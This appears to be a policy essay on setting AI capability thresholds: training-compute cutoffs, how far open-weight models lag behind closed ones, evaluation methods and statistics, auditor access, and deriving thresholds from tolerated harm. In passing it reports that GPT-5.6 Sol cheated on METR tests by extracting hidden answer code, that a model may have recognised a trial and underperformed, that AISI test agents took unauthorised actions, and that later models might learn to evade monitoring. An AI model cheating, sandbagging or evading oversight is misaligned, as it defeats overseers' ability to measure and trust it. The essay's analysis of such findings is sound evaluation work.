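Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. No other property of a model is as easy to estimate that early. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will perform just over 10^25 operations in 30 days. The company that owns the data centre can make the same calculation, so outsiders may be able to check the developer's figure.

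Lawmakers have relied on training compute as an indicator. Under EU law, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such a risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

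In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for reporting models to the government, and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both thresholds lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. California and New York have since used 10^26 in their own laws on frontier models.

How many models exceed each line is hard to say, since developers often keep the figure to themselves. Epoch AI publishes estimates for some models alongside their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A selection:

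| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated training FLOP | Index score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
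| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher. Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scores about the same. Of these six models, only Grok 4 exceeds 10^26, and neither open-weight model reaches 10^25. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, so any current count of models above these thresholds would involve a lot of guesswork.

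Such figures become outdated mainly because developers learn to get more from each operation. The order's parameter count became outdated in the same way, as Llama 3 8B beat a model almost nine times its size on several benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues also point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. It is then unclear how much of the stronger model's compute should count towards the weaker model's total.

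A finished model can also improve without more training compute if it can use more tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, to work on a task. In a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could manage hacking tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when its budget was two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when its budget was ten million.

Small biological models are a different problem because they were below the general thresholds from the beginning. NTIA noted that some tools for designing proteins or DNA have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far below the "tens of billions" in the order's definition. People can also make deepfake videos on a personal computer. In such cases, the type of data a model was trained on is a better clue to its risk than its size, which is presumably why the order set a lower compute threshold for biology.

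#### Compute as a filter

Belfield defends compute thresholds on the grounds that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. By then thieves may have taken the weights or the model may have caused harm. A compute threshold gives officials a reason to examine a model earlier, and spares the many developers who never come near it. Bommasani and colleagues are less keen on compute, but they similarly argue that if governments use it at all, it should be a low-effort first filter that selects models for closer inspection, not the only test.

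This is a good answer to the complaint that large models may be harmless, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces only an inspection, a small expense compared with the training run. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody inspects. Belfield expected governments to raise the 10^26 threshold over time so that it would apply to only a few systems, but each increase would worsen this problem by leaving efficient models like Kimi K2.5 further below it.

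Regulators therefore need another way to cover models that the filter misses. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its size, its benchmark results, or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to such models. Bommasani and colleagues think lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as update its value. They advise against using company size instead, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build very influential models.

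Belfield explicitly assumes that progress will continue to come mostly from more compute, and he wrote that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. The open-weight models in the table suggest that this has happened to some extent. But the 10^25 threshold still covers GPT-5 and the other closed models in the table, and new capabilities have tended to appear first in closed models. Officials could use compute to identify the leading models and then ask how soon models that cost much less to train will catch up.

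### The policymaking runway

NTIA wanted the government to track the policymaking runway, the time open models need to catch up with closed ones, by comparing the two on complex tasks over time. Several groups now publish estimates:

| Date | Who measured it | What they compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 4 months |
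| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The newest general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open models took to match scores that closed frontier models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Officials who plan around the average lag will be late whenever one developer is faster than the rest, because a single open release is enough to end the time they have to prepare.

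The lag also depends on the skill being tested. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

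AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them and a model may stall through poor planning as easily as through poor hacking. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Even so, these results suggest that open models take longer to catch up on long, unsupervised attacks than on individual skills, and the gap on long attacks is the relevant one for the hospital case.

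Measuring how many months open models lag behind closed ones does not capture how much cheaper open models are to run. AISI estimated that one attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four on these networks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

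#### Why the past lag may not hold

All these figures describe capabilities that open models have already matched, so they don't establish how long open models will take to match the newest ones. Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend on the cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI combined. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. CAISI, the American testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model when it came out.

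*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November article in Tom's Hardware, suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, and the article describes two new obstacles for them. The US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres, and American developers had made their models harder to distil. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from a few weeks later, does not yet show the gap widening, though chip shortages would affect future models more than finished ones.

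It could also narrow. AISI's measurements fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Officials would be unwise to rely on extrapolating from either set of figures.

#### What is left of four months

Suppose an open model follows a closed one after four months, or 120 days. If testers take 30 days to establish that the closed model has the dangerous ability, and a government review takes another 30, the maximum under Executive Order 14409, then 60 days remain to write a rule and bring it into force.

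That is very little. NTIA took about five months from its call for comments to its report in July 2024, and the report imposed no obligations on anybody. A rule that took 150 days would arrive 90 days after the open model. A rule that officials had drafted in advance, and could bring into force in 14 days, would arrive 46 days before it. The same sum for other lags, using the same assumptions about testing and review:

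| Lag | Days left after testing and review | Days left after a 150-day rule-making | Days left after a 14-day activation of a ready rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 33 | 117 too late | 19 |
| 120 days (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 60 | 90 too late | 46 |
| 210 days (AISI's upper figure) | 150 | 0 | 136 |
| 270 days (Tom's Hardware) | 210 | 60 | 196 |

The times for testing and activation are guesses, and a legal challenge could make all of them wrong. But the ordinary process finishes with time to spare only at the longest lag in the table, while the prepared rule takes effect in time at every lag. Choosing possible responses in advance, as NTIA asks officials to do, therefore looks necessary for restricting publication at all.

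Early access also gives officials more time, because these lags start at the closed model's release and any work finished before then does not count against them. If the government completes its 30-day review before release, as the June order allows, the 60 days in the four-month case become 90. Starting the tests during training would save more time.

The runway is useful even where no rule can take effect in time. AISI treats it mainly as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. But defenders differ in how fast they can use it. One critic of open release argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week. If a hospital needed six months to replace its remote-access software,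 and the open model followed the closed one by four months, a warning at the closed model's release would leave it exposed for two months. It would need to start work in response to an earlier and less certain indicator, such as a notice that a very large training run was about to begin.

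## How good the evidence behind an indicator must be

In the invented hospital case, officials must consider a response once a model takes over more than 25 per cent of simulated hospital networks unaided. Suppose a testing body reports 30 per cent. Officials would want to know how closely the simulated networks resemble a hospital's, how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model, how many attempts the figure is based on, what counted as a takeover, and whether a real gang with the same model would do as well. A mistake on any of these points could put the model on the wrong side of the threshold, however careful the testers were about the others.

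How good the evidence behind an indicator must be depends on the response it triggers. A rough score can justify a closer look at a model, but restricting the model's release requires the significant evidence that NTIA wanted.

### Choosing the task

AISI tests models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which tests one skill in isolation. In a cyber range, the model has to chain many steps across a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed expert-level capture-the-flag exercises 73 per cent of the time. It also finished the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI later tested open models, in 3 of 10 attempts.

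A threshold of "50 per cent on a hacking test" would therefore mean very little until someone named the test. In the hospital case, the range suits the step where the gang spreads through the network, and the exercises suit the earlier step where it exploits a newly published flaw.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) looked for a single test in biology that could play the same role as the range, and found none. It separately assesses how much models help with information, with design, and with the full chain of work from plan to result. Models already give so much help with information that the tests can hardly register more. Help with design is substantial and still growing. Help with the full chain looks low and uncertain, and has not risen steadily from one model to the next. Officials who chose an information test as their indicator would conclude that models had crossed the threshold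 long ago, while those who chose a test of the full chain might see no clear change.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability "elicitation". It includes writing good instructions, giving the model suitable tools, switching off its refusals, and letting it work long enough. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it would be if a patient attacker used it.

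The token budget alone can change a result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. For its set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the low cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably completed five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the cap, it also completed the sixth on every attempt.

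The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, because it affects every model in the series, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since attackers can buy more tokens.

Safety precautions can also lower a model's test score. AISI gave agents internet access in its July tests because real attackers have it. After the agents took unauthorised actions, AISI paused its riskiest tests and then tightened the controls (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The tighter controls are justified, but a model that cannot look up documentation or download a tool may do worse in a test than it would for a criminal, so testers should report the restrictions alongside the score.

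### How many runs

A model's behaviour varies between attempts, so a success rate from ten attempts is partly luck. The table shows AISI's completion counts on The Last Ones, with exact 95 per cent intervals calculated from them. The Decoder reported the first GPT-5.5 result, and the second comes from AISI's later post.

| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
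| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The interval contains the success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, it runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 65 per cent, three or fewer completions would occur in only about 2.5 per cent of such tests, so statisticians treat higher rates as ruled out. If the true rate were 7 per cent, three or more would be about equally rare, which sets the lower limit.

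Every interval in the table includes 50 per cent. If officials had set a threshold there, they could not say with much confidence from any of these results whether a model had crossed it. The same is true of any result from 2 to 8 completions in 10. The counts alone also do not show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better than the first, because two identical models that each succeeded half the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never finished it.

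The number of runs needed for a given precision comes from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected success rate and d is the acceptable error on either side. With p at 0.5, the value that requires the most runs, and d at 0.1, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 runs. Halving d to 0.05 quadruples the number of runs to about 384.

Running 96 attempts on a cyber range is affordable. AISI estimated about $85 per attempt for two older Claude models, which comes to roughly $8,200. A newer model might cost several times as much, but that would still be a small expense given the importance of the decision. Ten runs are enough for a first look, but a government that means to restrict a release based on a success rate should run more.

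Even 96 runs on one network would show only how the model performs on that network. The interval accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for differences between companies' networks. If the threshold concerns hospitals in general, ten attempts on each of ten different networks would be more informative than a hundred attempts on one. But networks are expensive to build, and in May 2026 AISI had only two.

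Testers can also learn more from each run by recording how far the model got. In a completion count, an attempt that ended at step 30 counts the same as one that ended at step 2. Over all its attempts, the first Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, a difference that officials could have tracked before any model finished. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones for the same purpose. Steps vary in difficulty, so a model at step 16 is not necessarily halfway to a successful attack.

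Some official results already include uncertainty estimates. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) plots success rates with 95 per cent intervals. Choosing a threshold includes deciding whether officials should respond to the middle of such an interval or to its upper end.

### Scoring

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research non-profit, got three very different readings of the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that revealed the tests its work would face.

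| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

A threshold at 40 hours, about one working week, would lie between the figure obtained by counting cheating as failure and the one obtained by counting it as success. The usual method, counting it as failure, is reasonable because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But some of those runs might have succeeded honestly if the loophole had been closed, so this method probably gives too low a figure, and counting cheating as success too high a one. A government that uses such an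 indicator should set the scoring rule before the test, so that whoever writes up the results cannot choose which side of the threshold the model falls on.

The tests themselves can be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. In June Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

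Such errors in a test matter little while models still fail most of it. Once the best models solve nearly every question that can be solved, most of their remaining failures may come from errors in the test. A threshold near the top of the scale would then measure the quality of the answer key more than the models' ability.

### From a score to a person with a model

For most kinds of misuse, the harm depends on what a person can do with a model's help. The best public evidence comes from a biology trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched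 off.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks used a harmless stand-in to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

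Four people in the model group completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19 per cent without a model and 40 per cent with one. They calculated that, with so few completions, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Running 640 people through eight weeks of laboratory work takes far more work than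 repeating a cyber test 96 times.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group. More people in the model group also reached almost every intermediate step. The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is suggestive at most, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

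Whether this evidence is good enough depends on the threshold. If officials had decided to act when models doubled a novice's success rate, they could not tell from the trial whether that had happened. If they had chosen a fivefold increase, the trial would be fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached it.

The models scored better than experts on several written biology tests, but the result in the laboratory was modest. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and in the DNA task the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. These results suggest that a model's high score on written questions is weak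 evidence about what a beginner can do with it in the laboratory.

The trial could overstate or understate what a beginner can do with AI. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so a real beginner would face obstacles that they did not. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

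Other studies are smaller or involve no laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of the developer Reflection's Beam model. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to help them write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol would need. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant.

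Reflection's comparison suits its purpose, which was to estimate the marginal risk of releasing Beam when Kimi K3 was already available. But if two models help equally, that doesn't show how much either helps compared with a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing uplift figures from studies that differ this much in method. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and reporting results by the user's expertise.

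### What more runs cannot fix

Repeating a test narrows the interval around its result, but it does not correct the error that comes from measuring the wrong thing.

Some tests have become too easy. Once a model completes nearly every task, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability, and officials cannot tell how far it has moved past a threshold. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take a person 16 hours or more, so METR's longest measurements rest on very few tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's shorter set on every attempt, even with the low token cap, so more attempts at those six would not have shown how much more it could do.

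AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Models solved it in the first round of testing. The range simulates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route for an attacker. To succeed, a model had to obtain a credential that would give it administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes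 in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74 per cent on that network, which would be enough to show that a model had crossed a 50 per cent threshold. They don't indicate how much harder a network these models could defeat.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, whose results dipped in a biology uplift trial. The model may have been less helpful than its predecessor, or it may have worked out that it was in a trial and underperformed. Testers cannot tell which from the score alone, and if the model recognised the test every time, repeating it would only make the low score look more certain. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, if the developer lets them see it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment.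 METR would be more worried, in some respects, by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Results and trend estimates also go out of date. A newer version of Mythos Preview, released under the same product name, completed The Last Ones 6 times, up from 3 for the earlier version. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. In biology, Hong and colleagues point to newer specialised tools that make fewer of the sequence errors that held their participants back.

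Evidence about attackers is the hardest to get, because no test of a model can supply it. Lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, and lack of skill still holds them back. An organised group can combine the same help with people and equipment it already has. Insiders can sometimes avoid checks altogether. Well-funded states may gain proportionally less, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. Intelligence agencies and criminologists are the ones to estimate how many groups fall into each category and what they are trying to do. Their estimates will be uncertain, but leaving attackers out of the calculation means assuming that everyone resembles the people or software in the test.

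### What a success shows and what a failure shows

If a model completes an attack under fair conditions, it can do so under those conditions, but the result can still be misleading about anything beyond them. If it fails, the testers know only that they did not get it to succeed. The task may have been too hard, or something incidental may have caused the failure.

The first Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower for an incidental reason. AISI had designed that range to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first. It had little chance to show what it could do with the equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at such attacks.

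In September the outside evaluator Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By December AISI had watched the same model defeat a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be correct, since the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But an official who had taken the September result as proof that well-protected networks were safe would have been wrong about at least one of them.

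The success on Zero Energy needs qualifying. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router gave the models access to internal services that AISI had meant them to earn. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched for intruders. The lack of a security team may matter most, because evading detection is where GPT-6 Astra had improved least over the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52 per cent at evading detection and Sol 51 per cent, although Astra did better at finding and exploiting flaws.

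These flaws matter less when comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time, so the open router is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparisons on an imperfect test can be good evidence of progress even when the score itself is weak evidence about real companies.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models could do with more tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding them. It less clearly describes the risk to a monitored network, because the test did not include one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices it commonly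 sees. That judgement draws on knowledge of real networks that no model evaluation could provide.

A success on a realistic test can justify action fairly quickly, provided someone has checked that the model didn't use a shortcut. A failure needs more support before it is reassuring. Several testers must have tried hard to get the model to succeed, with its safeguards off and generous budgets, and it must still have failed by a wide margin, so a failure at step 30 of 32 is little reassurance.

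### Who produces the evidence

Developers can produce most of this evidence themselves. They have every version of the model, before anyone else does, and the records of how it behaved in training. Reflection could test an unreleased version of Beam without anyone's permission. But a developer wants to release its product, and readers of its report usually cannot tell which tests it ran but did not report.

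Government testers have no product to sell, but they need the developer to give them the model, with its safeguards disabled, early enough to run the tests properly. AISI had such access for Zero Energy. Its hardest test so far compares only OpenAI's products, but it has said it expects to test other companies' models in future.

Outside evaluators have specialist skills and can often publish more freely than an agency, but their access and freedom to publish depend on the contract. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions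 that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own framework. It may well have been right, but its time-horizon figures were unusable, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

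The access a tester needs depends on what it is trying to establish:

| What the tester wants to establish | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's best performance | The model with safeguards off, a large token budget, and time to build tools around it |
| Whether the model cheated or recognised the test | Its full written reasoning and a record of every action |
| Whether the safeguards hold | The version that users will get, and the developer's data on misuse |
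| What the model has done inside the company | Training and monitoring logs, incident records, and interviews with staff |
| How much the model helps people | Access for weeks, a comparison group and, for biology, a laboratory |

Testers can often do the work in the first row through an ordinary programming interface, but few outsiders see the internal records in the fourth row. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports broad agreement among researchers that deeper access allows better scrutiny,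 and that there are secure ways to provide it that companies have not yet put into practice.

Auditors' independence also needs protecting. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. The biology trial shows a workable compromise on funding. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders commented on the design and each had a seat on the advisory board, but they had no authority over how the researchers ran the trial.

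Even with more money and better contracts, tests run just before release would miss some evidence. METR wants to know whether later models are becoming better behaved or only better at evading the developer's monitoring. It thinks a conventional pre-release test cannot establish this, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

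## Where to set the level

In the invented hospital case, somebody has to explain why the threshold for taking over simulated networks is 25 per cent and not 10 or 40. A good explanation would start from how much harm people are willing to tolerate and work towards the test score.

The 25 per cent figure is a capability threshold, and the tolerated harm is a risk threshold. Most of the difficulty is in working out one from the other.

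### Why a limit on harm should help set a limit on ability

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability is only a proxy for the harm people want to prevent. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, since a model that is excellent at hacking may do little damage if its targets are well defended.

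Risk thresholds also let officials compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A developer's capability threshold for hacking might correspond to 5 expected deaths a year and its threshold for biology to 500, and without risk estimates nobody would notice the difference. A limit written down in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its own estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

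The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst events are rare. Estimates therefore depend heavily on judgement, and a company that has to stay under a limit can produce a low one without obviously cheating. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no single assessor produces the final figure.

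For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to check. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements. Risk estimates would also serve as a direct check in case a capability threshold was set at the wrong level. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its regulator or run more tests.

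This division of labour is sensible, but it only moves the uncertainty in the risk estimates to the choice of capability threshold. The uncertainty is easier to overlook there, because a score of 25 per cent looks like a measured value.

### From tolerated deaths to a test score

The derivation has five steps:

1. Choose the kind of harm, the amount that is tolerable, and the period it covers.
2. Describe a scenario: who attempts the attack, how often, and what happens if they succeed.
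3. Calculate how far a model may raise the chance of success before the added harm exceeds the tolerance.
4. Judge how much help, at which stage of the attack, would raise the chance by that much.
5. Choose a test of that kind of help, and the score that corresponds to it.

The third step uses a simple formula:

added yearly harm = attempts per year × rise in the probability of success × harm per success

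In an example with invented numbers, 200 groups each year attempt an attack that kills 1,000 people when it succeeds, and officials will tolerate 20 added expected deaths a year. The probability that an attempt succeeds can then rise by at most 20 / (200 × 1,000) = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

Suppose that without the model 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed. With the model, no more than 0.11 per cent may. To look for a rise of that size directly, researchers would compare people who have the model with people who do not. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

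n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of trials in which the model makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance (its power) of detecting a real rise from p₁ to p₂. If p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0011, the trial needs about 1.6 million people per group. Hong and colleagues' biology trial had 153 participants in total.

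The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is probably the figure that officials know least about:

| Attempts per year (invented) | Permitted rise in success rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 percentage points | About 23,500 |
| 200 | 0.01 percentage points | About 1.6 million |
| 2,000 | 0.001 percentage points | About 158 million |

Testing one stage of the attack is easier, though not easy enough. Suppose the attack has four stages with success rates of 20, 10, 25 and 20 per cent, which multiply to give the overall rate of 0.1 per cent. If the model helps only with the second stage, that stage's success rate may rise from 10 to 11 per cent, and a trial would need about 14,700 people per group to detect the difference. With 200 people per group, researchers could expect to detect a doubling, from 10 to 20 per cent, but a doubling would mean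 200 added deaths a year, ten times the tolerance. A trial of that size could therefore find no significant effect even if the true harm were several times the tolerance.

So officials cannot test the risk threshold directly, and have to ask experts what performance would correspond to a rise of one percentage point at the second stage. The experts might say that a model would provide that much help once it could correctly diagnose 60 per cent of a set of failed experiments. Testers can measure that with a few hundred questions, so 60 per cent becomes the capability threshold.

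The link between 60 per cent and one percentage point is a judgement, and officials should say so wherever they publish the threshold. They should also record who made the judgement, what those people assumed, and how far they disagreed. If the experts' answers ranged from 30 to 90 per cent, a cautious government would choose a figure near 30, and a later reader could see why. Without that record, people may defend the 60 per cent threshold for years as though it were a scientific finding.

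The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. As in the hospital case, a test of the model would miss any increase. Here a rise from 200 to 220 attempts would use up the whole tolerance, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) allows for such effects. It contains nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. For each model, it estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. It then relates these changes to scores on AI benchmarks. The estimates come partly from a Delphi survey of experts, so they still depend on judgement, but readers can see where that judgement is used.

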